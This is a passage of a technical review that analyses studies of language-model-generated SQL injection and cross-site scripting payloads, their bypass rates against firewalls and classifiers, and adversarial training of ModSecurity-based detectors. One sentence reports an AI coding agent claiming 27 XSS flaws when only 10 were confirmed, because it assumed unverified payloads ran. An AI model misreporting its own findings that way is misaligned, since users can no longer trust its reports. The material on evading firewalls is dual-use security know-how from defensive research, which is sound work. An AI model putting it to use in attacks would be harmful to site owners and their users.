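| Generator | WAF-Brain | CNN-WAF | ModSecurity, PL 1 | Coraza, PL 1 | Cloudflare | AWS |
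|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAGAS-GPT-4o | 74.56% | 61.72% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 49.50% | 0.00% |
| RADAGAS-DeepSeek | 92.49% | 78.39% | 0.28% | 0.16% | 10.18% | 0.42% |
| RADAGAS-Claude | 78.20% | 80.48% | 0.06% | 0.04% | 14.70% | 4.98% |
| RefleXQLi | 85.77% | 70.01% | 5.70% | 0.67% | 10.39% | 33.00% |
| GenSQLi | 56.98% | 57.40% | 16.26% | 14.74% | 20.58% | 16.18% |
| Traditional | 38.18% | 50.72% | 12.94% | 11.54% | 13.70% | 14.96% |
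| Plain GPT-4o | 60.28% | 51.16% | 0.54% | 0.32% | 7.28% | 0.92% |

At PL 2 and PL 3, no generator got more than 0.28% of its payloads past ModSecurity or 2.10% past Coraza.

The traditional generator, which uses no language model, is the most useful comparison for the classifiers. It got 38.18% of its payloads past WAF-Brain and 50.72% past CNN-WAF. A good classifier should let far fewer through. The two networks that Qu and colleagues trained, for example, missed about 0.1% of unaltered attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Part of the classifiers' failure must therefore come from weak training rather than from the use of language models to generate payloads.

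The contrast with the CRS supports this. RADAGAS works from published attacks, which firewall rule writers also know, and the CRS stopped nearly all of its payloads. Karakoc and Yilmaz conclude that the classifiers had not been trained well enough to recognise known attacks. They caution that both classifiers are research prototypes trained on public data and that commercial ones may do better.

The language models often did worse than the traditional generator against rule-based firewalls. At paranoia level 1, 12.94% of the traditional generator's payloads got past ModSecurity, compared with at most 0.28% from any version of RADAGAS. Results on AWS were similar, except that RefleXQLi did much better there than any other generator.

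A firewall with a measured bypass rate of 0.00% could still have a true rate as high as 0.06%, according to the same 3/n limit used for false positives, if the 5,000 payloads were independent. But only 23.18% of RADAGAS-GPT-4o's payloads were unique, or about 1,160 of 5,000. Counting each of those once raises the limit to about 0.26%, or one payload in 390.

The two commercial firewalls had different weaknesses. RADAGAS-GPT-4o got nearly half its payloads past Cloudflare and none past AWS, while RefleXQLi did three times as well on AWS as on Cloudflare. Testing with a single generator can therefore make a firewall look much stronger or much weaker than it is.

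RADAGAS-GPT-4o's 49.50% bypass rate against Cloudflare also includes many repeats. The rate means 2,475 passes, but the generator produced only about 1,160 unique payloads, so more than half of the passes must have been repeats. The whole result could rest on a few patterns that Cloudflare's firewall failed to recognise. The repeats are also odd because the system was supposed to discard payloads that were too similar to earlier ones.

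### The published average includes the database

Karakoc and Yilmaz rank the generators by average bypass rate, with RADAGAS-GPT-4o first at 22.73%. But that average has eleven components, not ten. The eleventh is the share of payloads that worked on MySQL, which measures something useful but isn't a bypass rate. A generator whose payloads all worked, and were all blocked by every firewall, would still average

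100% / 11 = 9.1%

Leaving out the database changes the order:

| Generator | Worked on MySQL | Published average | Average over ten firewalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefleXQLi | 27.80% | 21.21% | 20.55% |
| GenSQLi | 36.96% | 20.35% | 18.69% |
| RADAGAS-GPT-4o | 64.20% | 22.73% | 18.58% |
| RADAGAS-DeepSeek | 60.96% | 22.09% | 18.20% |
| RADAGAS-Claude | 60.52% | 21.73% | 17.85% |
| Traditional | 23.12% | 15.01% | 14.20% |
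| Plain GPT-4o | 21.44% | 12.90% | 12.05% |

RefleXQLi takes first place, and GenSQLi moves just ahead of all three versions of RADAGAS.

Even the corrected average is a poor estimate of how any particular firewall would perform, because six of its ten components come from the CRS. If the benchmark had included only one of those six configurations, ModSecurity at PL 1, RefleXQLi's average would have been about 41%. RADAGAS-DeepSeek's average of 18.20% combines about 85% on the classifiers, 5% on the commercial firewalls and 0.1% on the CRS.

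The choice of settings also favours RADAGAS. The researchers tried 24 combinations with GPT-4o and 12 with each of the other two models, then reported the best. RefleXQLi and GenSQLi had one combination each. The published average for RADAGAS-GPT-4o varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.55 percentage points, so an average of five runs has a standard error of

1.55 / √5 = 0.69

If all 24 combinations had been equally good, luck alone would typically have put the best one about 1.35 points above their true value. RADAGAS-GPT-4o's lead over RefleXQLi in the published ranking was 1.52 points, so luck of that size would explain most of it. The combinations probably weren't equally good, and luck may account for less, but the lead is too small to be good evidence that RADAGAS-GPT-4o is better.

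The same problems affect the paper's estimate of how much retrieval helps. Karakoc and Yilmaz report that RADAGAS-GPT-4o did 76.2% better than plain GPT-4o. Without the database, the improvement is 54%, and about two thirds of that comes from Cloudflare. RADAGAS-GPT-4o did slightly worse than plain GPT-4o on AWS and on both CRS firewalls at PL 1.

### How many payloads both passed and worked?

The benchmark reports how many payloads passed and how many worked, but not how many did both. The two rates still set upper and lower limits on the overlap.

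Suppose that 80 of 100 payloads pass a firewall and 60 of the same 100 work. The firewall blocked only 20, so even if all 20 were working payloads, another 40 working payloads must have passed. At the other extreme, all 60 working payloads passed. In general, if p is the percentage that passed and w the percentage that worked, the percentage that did both lies between

p + w − 100 (or 0, if that is negative) and the smaller of p and w

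| Generator and firewall | Passed | Worked on MySQL | Both passed and worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAGAS-DeepSeek, WAF-Brain | 92.49% | 60.96% | 53.5% to 61.0% |
| RADAGAS-Claude, CNN-WAF | 80.48% | 60.52% | 41.0% to 60.5% |
| RefleXQLi, WAF-Brain | 85.77% | 27.80% | 13.6% to 27.8% |
| Traditional, WAF-Brain | 38.18% | 23.12% | 0% to 23.1% |
| Traditional, CNN-WAF | 50.72% | 23.12% | 0% to 23.1% |
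| RADAGAS-GPT-4o, Cloudflare | 49.50% | 64.20% | 13.7% to 49.5% |
| RefleXQLi, AWS | 33.00% | 27.80% | 0% to 27.8% |

These limits assume that both rates describe the same payloads. They probably do, but Karakoc and Yilmaz describe the 200,000 payloads they tested as the "valid" ones, and it isn't clear how they chose them.

The criterion for a working payload is also unclear. RADAGAS had already discarded payloads that caused database errors, yet about 40% of its output failed the later check on MySQL. That check may have been stricter, for example by requiring a payload to have some effect. If it accepted any query that ran without an error, some of the "working" payloads may have had no effect.

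The limits are still narrow enough to settle some comparisons. RefleXQLi bypassed WAF-Brain at a rate close to RADAGAS-DeepSeek's, but produced at most about half as many payloads that both got past the firewall and worked. RefleXQLi is therefore not necessarily the most dangerous generator, even though it comes first in the corrected ranking.

RADAGAS-DeepSeek also clearly outdid the traditional generator on WAF-Brain, by at least 53.5% to 23.1%, and RADAGAS-Claude beat it on CNN-WAF by at least 41.0% to 23.1%. An attacker would have gained from using a language model against either classifier, even after discarding every broken payload.

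That advantage may not come from better disguise. At least 88% of RADAGAS-DeepSeek's working payloads passed WAF-Brain, but the share for the traditional generator's working payloads could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, given the published figures. If most of those passed too, WAF-Brain missed most working attacks from both generators, and the language model did better because it wrote more attacks that worked.

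### Starting from examples that already pass

In a separate experiment, Karakoc and Yilmaz adapted the 11 starting examples from *GenSQLi* to their own test application and gave them to RefleXQLi and the rebuilt GenSQLi. They also tested the adapted examples directly, without having a language model change them. These examples averaged 28.93%, GenSQLi's new payloads 29.84% and RefleXQLi's 35.78%. All three averages again include the database.

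Eleven examples and eleven targets make 121 tests, so 28.93% corresponds to 35 successes. GenSQLi's improvement of 0.91 percentage points is about one more success, which is too little to show that it improved on its examples. RefleXQLi's improvement of 6.85 points is about eight more. RefleXQLi would probably still be ahead if the MySQL database were left out, because its average over the ten firewalls was 29.52%, which is higher than that of the unaltered examples if at least three of them worked on MySQL.

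The examples changed RefleXQLi's results greatly, mostly on rule-based firewalls. The share of its payloads that worked on MySQL rose from 27.80% to 98.36%, so the limits in the last column are very close together.

| Firewall | Passed without examples | Passed with examples | Passed and worked, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAF-Brain | 85.77% | 81.83% | 80.2% to 81.8% |
| CNN-WAF | 70.01% | 66.55% | 64.9% to 66.6% |
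| ModSecurity, PL 1 | 5.70% | 50.19% | 48.6% to 50.2% |
| Coraza, PL 1 | 0.67% | 0.02% | at most 0.02% |
| Cloudflare | 10.39% | 45.96% | 44.3% to 46.0% |
| AWS | 33.00% | 50.65% | 49.0% to 50.7% |

None of the payloads passed at PL 2 or PL 3.

When RefleXQLi was given examples, the share of its payloads that both passed WAF-Brain and worked rose from at most 27.8% to at least 80.2%, although the bypass rate fell slightly. This is the benchmark's strongest result against a classifier, but it is not visible in the published average. The examples probably helped so much because they showed the model how a payload has to fit into the test application's query.

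The increase on ModSecurity is less surprising because Babaey and Ravindran originally chose the 11 examples because they had got past ModSecurity. The increase is also hard to interpret, since Coraza, which used the same rules, again let through almost none of the same payloads.

Karakoc and Yilmaz credit RefleXQLi's step-by-step reasoning for its lead over GenSQLi, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that reasoning because RefleXQLi also uses a second model as a critic. RefleXQLi also didn't lead against every firewall. When GenSQLi used the same examples, it got 89.71% of its payloads past WAF-Brain, nearly eight percentage points more than RefleXQLi.

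### Variety made little difference

A generator that produces more varied payloads might expose more gaps in a firewall. Karakoc and Yilmaz looked for a connection between variety and average bypass rate. They measured variety in several ways, such as by comparing the payloads' meaning, characters and query structure.

Across the seven generators, the share of unique payloads had almost no linear relationship with bypass rate. The correlation was −0.09, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. For example, all of RefleXQLi's payloads were unique, compared with 23.18% of RADAGAS-GPT-4o's, but RefleXQLi placed lower in the published ranking.

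With only seven generators, however, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.75 in either direction to reach the usual standard of statistical significance, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect. One measure of variety, based on short sequences within the payloads, was significant in two of its three tests, where more variety went with fewer bypasses. But the researchers ran 24 such tests, and about one in 20 will appear significant by chance.

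The 48 combinations of settings for RADAGAS allow a better comparison. One setting limited how similar a new payload could be to earlier ones. Looser limits were associated with slightly higher bypass rates. The correlation was 0.37, which would account for about 14% of the variation. This fits with the bypass rate being an average, since near copies of a payload that has already passed raise it, while trying something new risks another block.

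A defender, though, may need only one new rule to block a thousand near copies of one bypass, but ten rules to block ten unrelated bypasses. Karakoc and Yilmaz similarly point out that a firewall that learns to block recurring patterns would force an attacker to find more varied payloads. The average bypass rate doesn't distinguish near copies from unrelated bypasses, so the weak correlation doesn't mean that variety is unimportant in testing a firewall.

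### Older models, used without feedback

The benchmark's three language models date from 2024 and early 2025. In December 2024, *GenSQLi* counted GPT-4o among the models at the "cutting edge", but by December 2026 all three were well behind the best available. Newer models would probably write more payloads that work, and might disguise them better. RADAGAS's low bypass rates against the CRS are therefore weak evidence that rules can withstand current models.

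The lack of feedback may also have led the benchmark to understate what attackers can do. An attacker who sees that Cloudflare blocks nine payloads in ten can keep the tenth and build on it, and Cloudflare's own adaptive test found gaps by doing something similar. Karakoc and Yilmaz didn't give feedback to any of their generators, so we don't know how much it would have helped in this benchmark.

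Testing stronger classifiers could shift the results in the other direction. WAF-Brain and CNN-WAF let through so many of the traditional generator's payloads that another generator could not have done much better against them. A more informative test would count how many working payloads from a language model get past a classifier that blocks nearly all ordinary attacks at a known false positive rate.

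Other researchers can't easily extract that information from the existing data, because Karakoc and Yilmaz have kept their code private to prevent misuse and share their data only on request. Publishing the number of payloads that both got past the firewall and worked, for each generator and firewall, would remove much of the uncertainty without revealing the attacks.

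## Reworded cross-site scripting payloads: two experiments on classifiers

Most of the experiments so far used reworded SQL injections. Two experiments at Pennsylvania State University used cross-site scripting (XSS) instead. In both, language models wrote reworded payloads to add to a classifier's training data. The classifiers caught far more disguised attacks after this training in the 2025 experiment, but the added payloads made no useful difference in the 2026 one. The results conflict less than they seem to, because only the 2025 experiment clearly tested its classifiers on disguised attacks.

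### Why a test has to run the payload

An injected SQL fragment has to fit the query around it, but the whole query is in one language. A web page mixes several languages. OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* explains that browsers parse HTML, JavaScript, web addresses and style rules differently. The effect of a piece of text therefore depends on where the site puts it. For example, a browser shows `<b>sale</b>` as "sale" in bold if it is in a paragraph, but shows the tags as ordinary characters if it is in an image's tooltip.

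Some places in a page have incompatible requirements for a payload. In *Dancer in the Dark*, Kirchner, Möller and colleagues (2025) describe one place where a payload runs only if it starts with a particular prefix, and another where the same prefix causes a syntax error. They designed payloads to work in as many places as possible, but still needed seven to cover every case in a standard test collection. A firewall inspects the request before the site builds the page, so it normally can't tell where in the page the text will appear. OWASP advises against using firewalls to prevent XSS, partly because some XSS attacks happen entirely in the browser.

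A payload can also appear in a page without running. In *RECEIPT*, Lyu, Shieh and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code search 50 web applications for XSS flaws and judge its own findings. It reported 27 flaws, but the researchers confirmed only 10 by replaying them in a real browser. In most of the false reports, the agent had seen its payload in the page's text and assumed the script would run. The study looked for flaws in applications, not ways past a firewall, but the same mistake would make a broken payload look like a successful bypass.

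Pasini, Maragliano and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Site Scripting Adversarial Attacks Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a simpler check. Their program inserts a payload into a template page and counts it as an attack if the page's structure changes. It doesn't run any scripts, so it would accept a script with a typing error that stops it from running. It would also accept harmless markup such as `<b>sale</b>`.

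The team used this check to re-examine an evasion program that Chen and colleagues published in 2022. The program learns which of 27 changes to apply to a payload, and its only feedback is whether the detector flagged the result. The team's rebuilt version got 98% to almost 100% of attacks past three neural networks, each of which had been 99.83% accurate on ordinary payloads. Only 6% to 7% of the evading payloads failed the structure check. Unlike the AdvSQLi study, this experiment tested classifiers against an attacker who could see only their decisions, although each network had learned from fewer than 3,000 attacks.

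When Pasini and colleagues checked the payloads in the form that the networks received, over 90% no longer worked as attacks. The system replaces every word outside a small vocabulary with the same placeholder before scoring a payload, and the evasion program had learned to exploit this. The replacement didn't break the actual attacks, because a browser would receive the text without placeholders, but it removed information that the networks needed. A defender could look for this trick, since about 45% of the tokens in the evading payloads were outside the vocabulary, compared with about 6% in unaltered ones. Even when the researchers penalised the program for using the trick, 97% to 98% of attacks still got through.

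### How broken payloads distort a bypass rate

Suppose that a tester rewords 100 payloads, that 40 of them still work, and that a classifier lets 10 of those 40 through. The bypass rate for working attacks is 25%. If the tester never runs the payloads, the published rate also depends on what the classifier does with the 60 broken ones:

| | Working payloads that pass | Broken payloads that pass | Bypass rate, all 100 | Bypass rate, working only |
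|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken payloads look harmless | 10 of 40 | 48 of 60 | 58% | 25% |
| Broken payloads still look like attacks | 10 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 16% | 25% |

The classifier stops real attacks equally well in both rows, but its apparent bypass rate is 58% in one and 16% in the other. Counting broken payloads can therefore make a classifier look better or worse than it is.

### The 2025 experiment

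In *Leveraging LLM to Strengthen ML-Based Cross-Site Scripting Detection*, Miczek, Gabbireddy and Saha (2025) tested classifiers on obfuscated payloads, whose code is encoded or rearranged to hide it. After removing duplicates, they had 7,321 attacks and 12,038 benign samples, and used 80% for training and the rest for testing. Before filtering, about three quarters of the benign samples came from the source code of two JavaScript libraries rather than from visitors' input.

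The classifiers counted the words in each sample and ignored punctuation, which left them vulnerable to encoded payloads. For example, Base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters, turns the word `price` into `cHJpY2U=`. A classifier trained to detect `price` won't detect the encoded version, but a script can decode it when it runs.

For the first test, the researchers trained four kinds of classifier on plain payloads only. They then disguised each attack in the test set with one of four techniques: a JavaScript obfuscation tool, Base64, URL encoding, or splitting text into pieces that the script rejoins. They used the language model only for the second round of training, to generate disguised attacks that they mixed with plain payloads. The table shows the classifiers' block rates.

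| Classifier | Plain attacks | Disguised attacks | Disguised attacks, after mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 99.2% | 56.6% | 87.2% |
| Support vector machine | 99.7% | 51.3% | 91.3% |
| Logistic regression | 99.2% | 43.2% | 90.4% |
| Random forest | 99.6% | 52.3% | 98.8% |

The support vector machine's recall fell from 0.997 to 0.513, so it missed roughly 710 of the about 1,460 attacks in the test set instead of about four. Accuracy fell less, from 99.8% to 81.5%, because the classifier still recognised almost all the benign samples, which the researchers had not disguised.

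Mixed training restored most of the lost detection, but the test variants were probably similar to the training variants. Miczek and colleagues took CodeT5-small, a small language model trained on program code, and taught it to disguise payloads using examples from public obfuscation tools and their own scripts. The techniques included Base64, URL encoding and splitting keywords, and the first test used largely the same ones.

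The paper doesn't make clear which variants were used to test the retrained classifiers. Its introduction describes training and testing on data generated by the language model, but the results table mentions only "obfuscated data". If the test variants came from the language model, they had the same source as the training variants. If they came from the tools, the language model had learned from similar tools. Either way, the block rates in the last column don't show how the classifiers would handle an unfamiliar kind of obfuscation.

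It is also unclear how many payloads worked. The researchers ran some of the generated payloads in a browser and reported that "many" behaved like the originals, but gave no number. They don't report running the disguised attacks from the first test. In the paper's example of a disguised payload, the original only opens an alert box, while the supposed equivalent sends the visitor's cookies to another website.

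The researchers also found that the language model's variants were 28.1% more complex than those from existing tools. They measured complexity by Shannon entropy, which rises as the characters in a text become harder to predict. Random characters would also score highly, so the measure doesn't show that a payload works or is hard to detect.

### The 2026 experiment

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Obfuscated XSS Payloads for Machine Learning-Based Detection*, two of the same researchers, Gabbireddy and Saha (2026), then measured how often disguised payloads keep their behaviour. They ran the original and disguised versions of each payload in a controlled browser and recorded alerts, console messages, network requests and errors. They counted a match only if both versions produced the same record.

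They began with fixed recipes that each applied two changes in a row. Of the 200 results they checked, 88 matched the original, or 44%. The rate depended heavily on the recipe:

| Recipe | Matched the original | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Split strings, then insert comments | 30 of 39 | 77% |
| Change capitals, then split strings | 27 of 36 | 75% |
| Insert comments, then change capitals | 28 of 50 | 56% |
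| Insert comments, then encode characters as hexadecimal | 2 of 39 | 5% |
| Encode characters as hexadecimal, then split strings | 1 of 36 | 3% |

An encoded attack fails if nothing in the page decodes it. These results also make the 2025 block rates harder to interpret. If only 44% of the disguised attacks in that test had worked, the support vector machine could have blocked all of the working attacks or none of them and still had a 51.3% block rate. The share that worked may have been higher, since the 2025 test used different techniques and applied only one to each payload.

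Gabbireddy and Saha next asked a language model to disguise payloads. Before fine-tuning, 15 of its 100 outputs behaved the same as the original payload. After they fine-tuned it on fixed-recipe pairs that had passed the browser check, 22 of 100 did. If the two sets of outputs were independent, a difference of seven could easily be due to chance. The fine-tuned model's outputs matched the original's behaviour only half as often as those of the fixed recipes.

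The researchers conclude that current language models struggle with this task, but they don't name the model they used, and stronger models may do much better. In GenXSS, GPT-4o wrote working scripts 83% of the time, though it was generating new attacks and didn't have to reproduce the behaviour of an existing one.

The match rate can overstate the share of useful attacks. An unchanged copy of a payload would count as a match. If the original did nothing in the test page, perhaps because it was written for a different place, a broken version that also did nothing would match. The paper doesn't mention excluding such cases.

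Finally, Gabbireddy and Saha trained a random forest on the original data alone, then with all the generated payloads added, and then with only the matching ones added. Recall was 0.9963 with the original data alone and 0.9955 in both other cases. Of about 2,680 test attacks, the model missed 10 in the first case and 12 in each of the others, a difference too small to show that the added payloads did harm.

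### Why one experiment found a benefit and the other didn't

The experiments differ mainly in how much room the classifiers had to improve. In the 2025 experiment, classifiers trained on plain payloads missed about half of the disguised attacks, so training on disguised examples could help a great deal. In the 2026 experiment, the random forest already caught all but about ten of its test attacks. Gabbireddy and Saha describe no separate test on disguised payloads, so their result mainly shows that the additions didn't improve detection of ordinary attacks, and it leaves open whether they would have helped against disguised ones.

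The 2026 data may also have made the test easier. It has 13,420 attacks and 24,185 benign samples, the same totals as the 2025 collection before the team removed duplicates, which left 7,321 attacks. The later paper doesn't mention removing duplicates. If they remained, the random forest had probably seen many of the test attacks in training.

The researchers also say the generated payloads were a very small part of the 2026 training data. A few dozen examples among more than 10,000 attacks would have little influence on a random forest, whether they worked or not, which probably explains why keeping only the matching payloads made no difference. The experiment therefore can't show whether filtering out broken payloads would help if generated data made up a larger share.

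Filtering doesn't explain the 2025 improvement, because that team also trained on payloads it knew might be broken. A classifier can learn the patterns an obfuscation technique leaves from broken examples, and if the test attacks contain the same patterns, it will block more of them. But legitimate traffic can contain those patterns too, such as the login tokens that websites often send in a form of Base64.

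Ren, Qiang and colleagues (2023) studied whole JavaScript files, not firewall requests, in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of Obfuscation*. When they obfuscated only the malicious files in the training data, a detector called JSTAP caught every malicious file obfuscated in the same way. But it had learned to detect obfuscation instead of malicious behaviour, so it also flagged 81% of the obfuscated benign files and caught only 14% of the malicious files that were not obfuscated.

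The 2025 experiment reduced this danger by keeping plain attacks in the training data. But it apparently disguised only attacks, in both training and testing, so the classifiers' low false positive rate doesn't show how they would treat encoded text from ordinary visitors.

Ren and colleagues also measured how much the benefit of training on disguised files depends on the test files having the same disguise. After training on plain files, JSTAP missed an average of 22.3% of disguised malicious files. Training on files disguised with the same tool as the test files reduced this to 0.5%. When the training and test files were disguised with different tools, JSTAP missed about as many as it had after training on plain files.

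The 2025 improvement could be just as narrow, because its training and test variants were closely related. Neither Penn State experiment trained a classifier against an adaptive search, which could look for reworded payloads that the added examples didn't cover.

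## Training on adversarial payloads: ModSec-AdvLearn

Adversarial training means training a classifier on attacks made to evade it. In a journal paper published in June 2025, Floris and colleagues applied it to SQL injection in a system called ModSec-AdvLearn, using WAF-A-MoLE to make the attacks. They report gains of up to 30% in detection and up to 85% in robustness to reworded attacks, both relative to ModSecurity's own block rates. The robustness test used the same tool as the training. Much of the same team described an earlier version in *Adversarial ModSecurity* (Montaruli, Biggio and colleagues, 2023).

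### Learning the weights of the rules

ModSec-AdvLearn keeps the CRS's hand-written rules for SQL injection but discards the points that experts gave them. Each rule becomes a feature x that is 1 if the rule matches and 0 if it doesn't. ModSecurity already computes a linear score from these features:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the weights w are the experts' points, such as 5 for a critical rule. A training procedure can instead choose the weights from examples of attacks and legitimate traffic. A rule that often matches harmless requests then counts for less.

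In *ModSec-Learn*, Scano, Floris and colleagues (2024) tested this step without adversarial training. They used 25,000 benign samples based on real traffic and 25,000 SQL injections, some from public collections and some generated with sqlmap. They set aside a fifth of the data for testing. The table shows block rates at a 1% false positive rate.

| | PL 1 | PL 2 | PL 3 | PL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
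| ModSecurity | 92.50% | 75.45% | 68.55% | 68.55% |
| Logistic regression | 92.50% | 99.34% | 99.35% | 99.35% |
| Random forest | 92.50% | 99.41% | 99.45% | 99.45% |

Scano and colleagues describe this as an improvement of more than 45%, which is the relative increase from 68.55% to 99.45% at PL 4. But ModSecurity did much better at PL 1, its default, and the increase over that result is only 7.5%. This is still a large improvement in practice, because missed attacks fall from 375 to about 28 out of 5,000.

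Learning made no difference at PL 1, where only 20 rules were active. The classifier's only input is the list of matching rules, so whatever its weights, it gives an attack that triggers no rules the same score as a harmless request that triggers none. At the higher levels, training can adjust how much a match with each additional rule counts.

Some of the learned weights were negative, so matching those rules makes a request look more legitimate. This can improve accuracy on ordinary traffic, but it also lets an attacker lower a request's score by adding text that triggers one of those rules. This isn't possible with the CRS's own points, because triggering an extra rule can only raise the score.

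### Putting the attacker into the objective

Ordinary training chooses weights that minimise the loss L, a measure of how wrong the scores are on the training examples. Adversarial training assumes that an attacker changes the examples first. In its general form for rule matches, the objective is

min over w, b of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(yᵢ, w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + b)

where xᵢ is the list of rules that example i triggers, yᵢ is its label, b sets the threshold, and δᵢ is the attacker's change, which may switch up to k rules on or off. The inner "max" finds the most damaging change for the current weights, and the outer "min" looks for the weights that do best against it.

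With a linear score, the damage is easy to limit. Switching off a rule with weight 5 lowers the score by 5, and switching on a rule with weight −2 lowers it by 2. An attacker who can change k rules can therefore lower the score by at most

k × (largest weight, ignoring signs)

so penalising the largest weight during training limits what each change can achieve. Suppose that an attack triggers five rules and that the firewall blocks scores of 6 or more:

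| Weights of the five rules | Score | After silencing the heaviest rule | After silencing two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 9 | 4, passes | 3, passes |
| 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 | 9 | 7.2, blocked | 5.4, passes |

Both sets of weights give the original attack the same score. With uneven weights, the attacker only needs a wording that avoids the first rule. With even weights, the attacker has to avoid two rules at once, which is harder but may still be possible.

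Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that min-max training of a linear SVM can be equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the weights. If the attacker is limited by the total size of the changes, the penalty is on the largest weight. But their theorem assumes the attacker has a single budget to divide among all the training examples. Someone attacking a firewall has no shared budget, because rewording one attack doesn't restrict how much they can reword the next. For a firewall, the penalty is therefore a reasonable approximation to min-max training but isn't equivalent to it.

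Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, developed this approach for detecting Android malware. Their method, Sec-SVM, puts upper and lower limits on the weights. They simulated an attacker who knew the classifier completely and changed the most useful features first. An ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, while Sec-SVM's fell that far only after 15. On unaltered malware, Sec-SVM did only slightly worse than the ordinary SVM.

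Demontis and colleagues also point out that a classifier that uses few features is easier to evade, because the attacker has fewer to change. This matters for the claim that ModSec-AdvLearn can discard up to 50% of the CRS rules. The discarded rules may add nothing on ordinary attacks but could still catch a reworded one. The method for discarding rules also applies only to linear models, while the 85% gain in robustness came from a random forest, so a site can't assume it will get both benefits.

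### Training on actual rewordings

The attacker in the formula can switch any rule on or off, but real rewording is more constrained. Inserting a comment may stop one rule from matching and trigger another, and some rules may match a part that the attack needs to work. A classifier trained against changes that attackers can't make may lose accuracy for no benefit.

ModSec-AdvLearn therefore also trains on payloads that WAF-A-MoLE has actually rewritten. The 2023 version worked as follows:

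1. Train a classifier on 10,000 benign queries and 10,000 attacks.
2. Pick 5,000 of the attacks at random.
3. Run WAF-A-MoLE on each one to find a version with a low score.
4. Add the rewritten attacks to the training data and train the classifier again.

ModSec-AdvLearn generates the rewritten attacks and retrains the classifier only once. The retrained classifier has different weights and so different weaknesses, which the 5,000 rewritten attacks were not designed to exploit. To follow the min-max objective more closely, the team would have to keep generating new attacks and retraining.

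Musoke and colleagues trained their DistilBERT system very differently, and its results show why the choice of attacks matters. The network that produces the system's final score takes six probabilities from three other classifiers as input. During training, the researchers shifted these probabilities by up to 0.10 in whichever direction most increased the loss. The system was 99.77% accurate when they tested it with the same kind of shift.

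But an attacker writes queries and can't directly change the six probabilities. Against queries with inserted comments, the system did slightly worse (96.38%) than an SVM that used the same embeddings without adversarial training (97.21%). Adversarial training made the system robust to small changes in its internal numbers, but gave it no advantage over the SVM against any of the rewordings tested.

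*Enhancing Web Application Firewalls with BERT-GNN for SQL Injection Detection* (2026) reports an even weaker robustness test, which added random noise to the detector's features instead of searching for the most damaging change, as an attacker would. The paper leaves adaptive attackers to future work.

### What the 30% and 85% are relative to

Both headline gains come from the WAF-A-MoLE dataset at a 1% false positive rate. The baseline is ModSecurity at whichever paranoia level worked best.

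| Attacks | ModSecurity | Best trained model | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 66.82% | 87.00% | 20.18 | 30% |
| Reworded by WAF-A-MoLE | 45.86% | 84.90% | 39.04 | 85% |

The 85% is easy to mistake for a block rate, especially because the block rate on reworded attacks was 84.90%. About 15% of those attacks still got through, compared with 54% for ModSecurity.

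The 85% also combines two improvements, since ModSecurity had neither learned weights nor adversarial training. The results that Montaruli and colleagues published in 2023 make it possible to separate them. These figures are also for a false positive rate of 1%:

| Classifier | Unaltered attacks blocked | Reworded attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ModSecurity, PL 2 | 69.55% | 55.55% |
| Linear SVM, PL 4 | 82.52% | 57.85% |
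| Linear SVM, PL 4, adversarially trained | 82.02% | 70.40% |
| Random forest, PL 4 | 87.55% | 63.00% |
| Random forest, PL 4, adversarially trained | 84.45% | 78.95% |

The adversarially trained random forest blocked 23.4 percentage points more of the reworded attacks than ModSecurity did. Learning from data accounts for about a third of this gain and adversarial training for the rest. Adversarial training lowered the forest's block rate on unaltered attacks by only about three percentage points.

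Montaruli and colleagues put the benefit of adversarial training alone at 25%, which is the forest's relative gain at PL 4. But before adversarial training, the forest blocked more reworded attacks at PL 2 (68.25%) than at PL 4. Relative to that PL 2 result, the gain is only 16%.

In the 2025 experiments, adversarial training raised the average block rate for reworded attacks by 33% on the WAF-A-MoLE dataset. The gain was smaller for some models, such as logistic regression, on the ModSec-Learn dataset. That dataset is the better guide to how a firewall would perform, because its benign samples come from real traffic rather than a query generator.

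The 2025 paper's conclusion credits the 85% to "robust *linear* models", but its results section attributes it to the random forest. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the system, because an administrator could in principle copy a linear model's weights into ModSecurity in place of the experts' points, while a random forest would be harder to integrate.

### Does adversarial training work better here than for images?

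Montaruli and colleagues contrast their results with those for image classifiers, for which they say "adversarial training is not sufficient to achieve high levels of robustness". Their experiment gives some support to the idea that firewalls are easier to harden this way. They ran WAF-A-MoLE again on the hardened classifier, with access to its scores and up to 2,000 queries, so the test attacks targeted that model's own weaknesses. This makes the result more convincing than a test on old payloads would have.

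However, WAF-A-MoLE generated both the training and test attacks. Montaruli and colleagues argue that the two sets are independent because the tool optimised each set against a different model. They also argue that other tools would make the classifier look more robust than it is, since many use only some of WAF-A-MoLE's changes and optimise them less effectively. AdvSQLi is a counterexample, since it got up to 2.8 times as many attacks past the same neural networks as WAF-A-MoLE did. Neither version of the paper reports testing the hardened classifier with AdvSQLi, and the classifier was not among the ten firewalls in *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures*.

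A classifier trained on one tool's output may also learn to recognise the tool. Floris and colleagues checked for this by comparing how often each rule matched before and after WAF-A-MoLE reworded the attacks. More than a third of the rules matched less often afterwards. Other rules were unaffected, and some matched only the reworded attacks, as a side effect of the rewording.

Before adversarial training, most of the linear SVM's positive weights were on rules that WAF-A-MoLE could avoid. Afterwards, the SVM gave more weight to rules that WAF-A-MoLE's changes didn't affect and to rules that those changes triggered as a side effect. The added weight on the unaffected rules should help against any attacker limited to similar changes. But the rules triggered as a side effect help only if the attacker also triggers them, and a person or program that reworded the attack differently might avoid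 both these and the rules that WAF-A-MoLE avoids.

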